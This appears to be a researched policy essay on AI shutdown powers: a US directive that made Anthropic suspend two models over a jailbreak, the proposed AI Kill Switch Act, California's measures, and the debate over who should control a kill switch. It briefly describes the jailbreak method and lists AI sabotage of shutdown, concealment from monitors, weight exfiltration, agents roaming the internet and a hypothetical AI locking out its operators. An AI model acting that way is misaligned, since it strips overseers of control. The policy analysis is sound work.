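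The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check the nationality of so many users. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower response next time, but every user would have to prove their nationality, and Anthropic put the number of people with access at hundreds of millions.

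The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to harm. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical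 facts.

The government's caution had some merit. Anthropic expected that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and officials may have had intelligence they didn't want to share. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so pausing it was less disruptive than it would have been a year later. But the government published neither the directive nor a specific finding, so outsiders can't tell whether it had stronger reasons than the ones Anthropic answered.

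Access came back in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. In the meantime, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. This shows that the bypass was real and fixable, but not how dangerous it was. Perez thinks the staged, conditional reopening deserves attention because existing stop provisions barely cover this kind of process.

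The directive was certainly authentic. Its lawfulness is harder to assess because the government didn't state the legal basis. An executive order on AI that the president had signed a week earlier did not provide one, and its section on frontier models expressly excluded any power to require approval of new models. The two sides disagreed about whether the directive was justified. Even a perfect signature on the letter would not have settled whether the directive was lawful or justified.

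The government got a similar result from OpenAI that month without an order. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but under protest. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary agreements OpenAI had signed.

### Hosted, resisting and stolen models

The June case shows that a government can quickly end public access to a hosted model with a letter and no special equipment. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order worked because every customer reached the models through channels the company could close, and because the company was under US jurisdiction and chose to comply.

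The directive also called for the mildest of the four kinds of shutdown, the withdrawal of a service. As Anthropic described it, the company did not have to delete the weights or end the running copies, and American staff could keep using them. Anthropic only had to stop accepting requests from customers, which needs no cooperation from the model and doesn't disturb copies already running inside the company. The episode therefore provides little evidence about shutting down a model that resists.

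The order would not have affected a stolen copy. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights on 11 June, it could have used them throughout the 19 days, while the cyber-defenders in the Mythos programme had lost their access. An order of this kind makes theft more damaging because it takes the model away from the defenders who obey it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the directive, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill to give the government a power designed for the purpose. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

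The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would create both a duty and a power. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. This duty would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

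The power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary may give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
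- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so the Secretary could act before harm occurs in the other three. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to carry it out, preserve the weights and the system's records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

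A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no reply counts as a refusal. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold.

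As written, the bill might not have applied to either the June directive or the Hugging Face intrusion, though its sponsors say it addresses both. A user who jailbreaks a model without causing harm doesn't fit easily into any of the four categories. The intrusion began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But that argument wouldn't overcome the requirement that the system be offered to third parties.

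The revenue threshold has a similar weakness. If it applies to each model separately, no model could qualify in the year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt until 2027 at the earliest. The department could probably fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

The reporting deadline is long, giving a company 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department. If a model were sending out its own weights at 10 megabits per second and the company knew but could not stop it, the model could send 81 percent of the 2-terabyte file by the deadline. The cap of 1 megabit per second would limit that to 8 percent.

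The bill also does not require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism from attackers or to prevent theft of the weights. It exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, which might keep attackers from learning how the shutdown mechanism is designed, but it sets no standard for the design. A company that discovers a technical defect has 30 days to correct it before it counts as a violation, which is a long time if the defect is a shutdown switch that doesn't work. The department must verify that the company has obeyed an order, but the bill does not specify how the company can verify that the order came from the department.

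At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The new bill would have a good chance of a hearing, because Democrats were about to take over the House and its Democratic members had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November.

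### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a bill the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to protect them against unauthorised access and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. This definition excludes stolen copies, so the shutdown requirement depended on the security requirement to prevent theft. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

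Two years later, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Newsom returned to the idea. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order requires a state agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to state law by 16 November, but it creates no power to shut down AI systems. Newsom named the experts five days after signing the order, in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

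One possible change is to give frontier models a kill switch, which an independent verification organisation would continually test. Other changes would place such organisations inside AI laboratories and add loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Newsom's order | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | Left open | Conditions the developer sets in its safety plan |
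| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Left open | The developer |
| What must be stoppable | Answers, user access, single accounts and the whole system | Frontier models | Training and all copies the developer controls |
| Review of a stop | Reconsideration, then a federal court | Left open | None, since the developer decides |
| Security | No duty | Regular tests that the switch works | Protection against unauthorised access to the model |
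| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In force, but only as a request for advice | Vetoed |

One clear advantage of Newsom's order over the federal bill is that it calls for checking whether a shutdown switch is technically feasible and likely to work before anyone requires one, and for ongoing testing by someone other than the company. But California doesn't have to publish its criteria for the verification organisations until 1 May 2027, so approved testers won't be available soon. The order also doesn't address who should be allowed to use the switch.

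Congress might prevent California from going further. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would in its original form stop states from adding their own rules on AI developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state rule that outside verifiers must test each company's switch could well count as an audit requirement. In November one of the bill's sponsors published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

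### How often anyone stops an AI system, and what the law requires

Perez started with some 1,400 reports of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Two language models from different laboratories classified the reports independently. Perez fixed the classification protocol in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the categories until they give an interesting result. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training, since accurate language models tend to make the same mistakes.

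Perez's roughly 970 incidents without a stop show that harm often runs its course without anyone intervening, but the figure doesn't measure how often stop mechanisms fail. The reports describe harm that somebody noticed, so they probably leave out many cases in which an operator saw a problem early and quietly switched the system off. In some of the incidents without a stop, no stop was possible, for instance because a false image had already spread. The figure also doesn't show how many of the people involved had a working switch and failed to use it.

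In the legal half of the study, Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act would do somewhat better because it would require companies to preserve weights and records, but it has no rule for ending an order and no conditions for restarting.

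The best-known stop clause, in the European Union's AI Act, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Perez objects that such requirements seldom specify who may press the button and when, what to do if the system resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The clause regulates product design, much like the 1893 US law that made railways fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed but gave no official the power to halt a train. Korean law goes a little further by providing for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services.

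### Should a government hold the switch?

Supporters of a government switch point out that a company can stop only its own systems and loses money when it does. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the Lieu and Moran bill, describes two hypothetical cases in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. In one, a regulator learns of an imminent emergency and has to halt several companies' systems at once. In the other, a developer sees a serious problem in a rival's model and spends hours or days looking for someone at the rival company who will listen. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites the four days when OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked as a reason for a switch, though a switch would have been of little use until someone traced them.

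The June directive provides a stronger argument. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a Lawfare article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government can do a great deal to control frontier AI on national-security grounds, but that no consistent body of law determines when it may act or what it must show first. If he is right and a statute is rejected, AI companies would still face government shutdowns, but under laws written for other purposes and without deadlines, published reasons or a specified appeal.

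Opponents can accept all of that and still fear the power to order a shutdown. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also in Lawfare, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have not settled who would operate them, what they would turn off and what would justify using them. An official who can halt a company's main product can extract favours from the company without giving an order. A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the model, and a company that has to obey first and appeal later can't protect them. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes furthest, claiming in its title that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. It opens with a rogue AI that has locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers, and in that case a legal order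 to those operators would achieve nothing.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "switch" to mean both the authority to order a company to stop its model and a device with which officials could stop the model themselves. A device would work even on an unwilling company, but it is worth attacking, for the reasons Nvidia gave. Authority alone gives hackers much less to attack, but it depends on the company being able and willing to obey. The Lieu and Moran bill creates only the authority, so the objection about hackers applies to it mainly because they could forge orders. The objections about abuse and harm to users still apply in full.

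The case for a statute authorizing the government to order shutdowns looks strong, because the government has already shown that it will act without one. There is a much weaker case for giving the government a shutdown device. The device would help mainly if a company defied both the law and the fines or lost control of its systems, and in those cases a manual breaker that an inspector could access would be harder to hack.

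The bill's sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result leaves open who should be able to order a shutdown.

The two sides are closer on safeguards than their headlines suggest. Anthropic asked for a statutory process in June, and the bill's sponsors have already included proportionate orders, a report to Congress and review by a court. Several additions would answer objections without weakening an urgent stop:

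- *Written reasons.* The order would name the legal provision and the incident, so that the company's lawyers could check whether it was lawful.
- *An end date.* A stop would lapse after, say, seven days unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence. An official could then not halt a model indefinitely by doing nothing.
- *Conditions for restarting.* The government would state what the company has to fix, as eventually happened in June with the new classifier.
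- *A procedure for proving that an order is genuine.* The department and each company would exchange keys and contacts in advance and rehearse with them.
- *A duty to secure and test the stop path.* California's outside verifiers would be a reasonable model for the testing.

It is harder to agree on how much of the evidence the company should see. A company can't repair a flaw or contest a finding that it hasn't seen, but a written description of a working jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of the flaw. The government could show the material to a few cleared employees and to the court in closed session. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. That would help most when the company holds the evidence. In June the government held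 it, and an equivalent right for the company would have let Anthropic start work on the actual problem sooner.
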